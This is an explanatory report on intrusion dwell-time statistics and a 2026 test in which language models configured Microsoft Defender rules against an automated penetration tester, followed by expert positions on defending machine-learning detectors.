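Incident responders measure dwell time, the period between an intruder's arrival and detection. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median across investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who had obtained jobs with their targets. In the Sophos incidents the median was three days.

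The two medians describe different customers. Of the organisations in the Sophos data, 84% had fewer than 1,000 employees, and many already paid Sophos to monitor their networks. The median was two days for monitored customers and five for those who called for help after an incident. Both companies' figures leave out undetected intruders.

A median can also rise without any kind of intruder becoming harder to detect. If three intrusions last 5, 11 and 20 days, the median is 11. Adding two espionage cases of 100 and 150 days raises it to 20, although the first three are unchanged. Mandiant's median rose in a similar way, and the company attributes the increase largely to long intrusions. In many of these, the intruder hid in devices at the edge of the network, such as routers, which typically lack standard security monitoring.

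Those intruders avoided the detector instead of fooling it. Sophos found unprotected systems in 29% of its cases and traced 67% of incidents to stolen or guessed passwords and other compromised identities. An attacker who logs in with a real password may not need malware at first, so even a perfectly robust malware classifier would have nothing to detect at that stage. These figures support Apruzzese and colleagues' view that attackers choose the easiest route, but they don't show that classifiers work well when attackers do encounter them.

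In 52% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, the organisation itself was the first to find signs of the intrusion, up from 43% a year earlier. Kutscher says most successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures, and does not consider 2025 the year breaches became the direct result of AI.

### An automated intruder against a commercial product

Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, tested Microsoft Defender XDR, a commercial security product, on a laboratory network of eight computers. The intruder was an automated penetration tester, software that attacks a network with its owner's permission. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller security model from Cisco, defended the network by choosing which of Defender's protective rules to turn on. Prinos and Brush work for Horizon3.ai, which sells the penetration tester.

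Before the models changed any settings, the product detected between 95.7% and 100% of the recorded attack events but prevented at most 3.2%. In the final rounds it detected between 86.1% and 100%. Prevention stayed below 4% in six of the eight trials and reached 15.4% in the best one.

These percentages don't show how often the intruder succeeded, because blocking one important step can stop the rest of an attack, while blocking dozens of minor ones may not. Detection helps only if someone responds in time, which is hard in an operations centre that receives tens of thousands of alerts a day.

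Prinos and Brush also had to weaken the defence to run the test. In early trials, the product's automatic response locked accounts, isolated computers and stopped the intruder so thoroughly that several consecutive runs produced almost no data. The researchers then switched off the protection that relies on Microsoft's servers and cleared old alerts and restrictions between experiments, a reset that a real intruder would not normally get.

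The two language models added little that the researchers could measure. In their respective trials, rules chosen by Claude accounted for 1.8% of the recorded blocks and rules chosen by Cisco's model for 0.7%. Microsoft's automatic response accounted for the rest. One of the most frequently chosen rules reacted only to harmless system activity. The product's logs may undercount blocks, because they record some repeated events only once an hour.

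Microsoft's automatic response also varied without any change in settings, recording 111 blocking events in one baseline attack and 991 in another two days later. A single test of such a product is therefore a poor guide to its performance the following week. Prinos and Brush present their work mainly as a method of testing, and their results come from one product, one automated intruder and one small network.

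### Positions on keeping pace

Official bodies have been cautious about defences for individual models. NIST's 2025 taxonomy calls for every evaluation to include adaptive attacks, and after the Cylance bypass the CERT Coordination Center advised against relying on machine learning alone. Both positions concern whether an attacker can evade a model, and do not imply that a product with several kinds of protection must fail.

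Academics disagree mainly about where defenders should spend their money. Apruzzese and colleagues want researchers to study whole systems and measure what attack and defence require, including people's time. They see value in a defence that stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Nasr and colleagues think defenders should protect a model better when it has become the easiest part of a system to attack. Both groups accept that a defence can be useful without being perfect, but they differ on how soon attackers are likely to target the model.

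Security companies are generally more confident. Unit 42 says that existing defences detect AI-enabled malware regardless of how AI was used to develop it. Sophos wrote in its review of incidents up to October 2025 that AI did not meaningfully change how organisations should defend their networks, but it wrote this before finding the intruder's test laboratory. Kutscher urges organisations to respond faster, because criminals who gain access to a network now pass that access to a second group after a median of 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022.

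These companies have the best view of real attacks, but they also sell the defences they are judging. Independent tests have sometimes been less favourable. Prinos and Brush cite an earlier study of eleven commercial endpoint products in which most neither blocked nor logged the majority of attacks.
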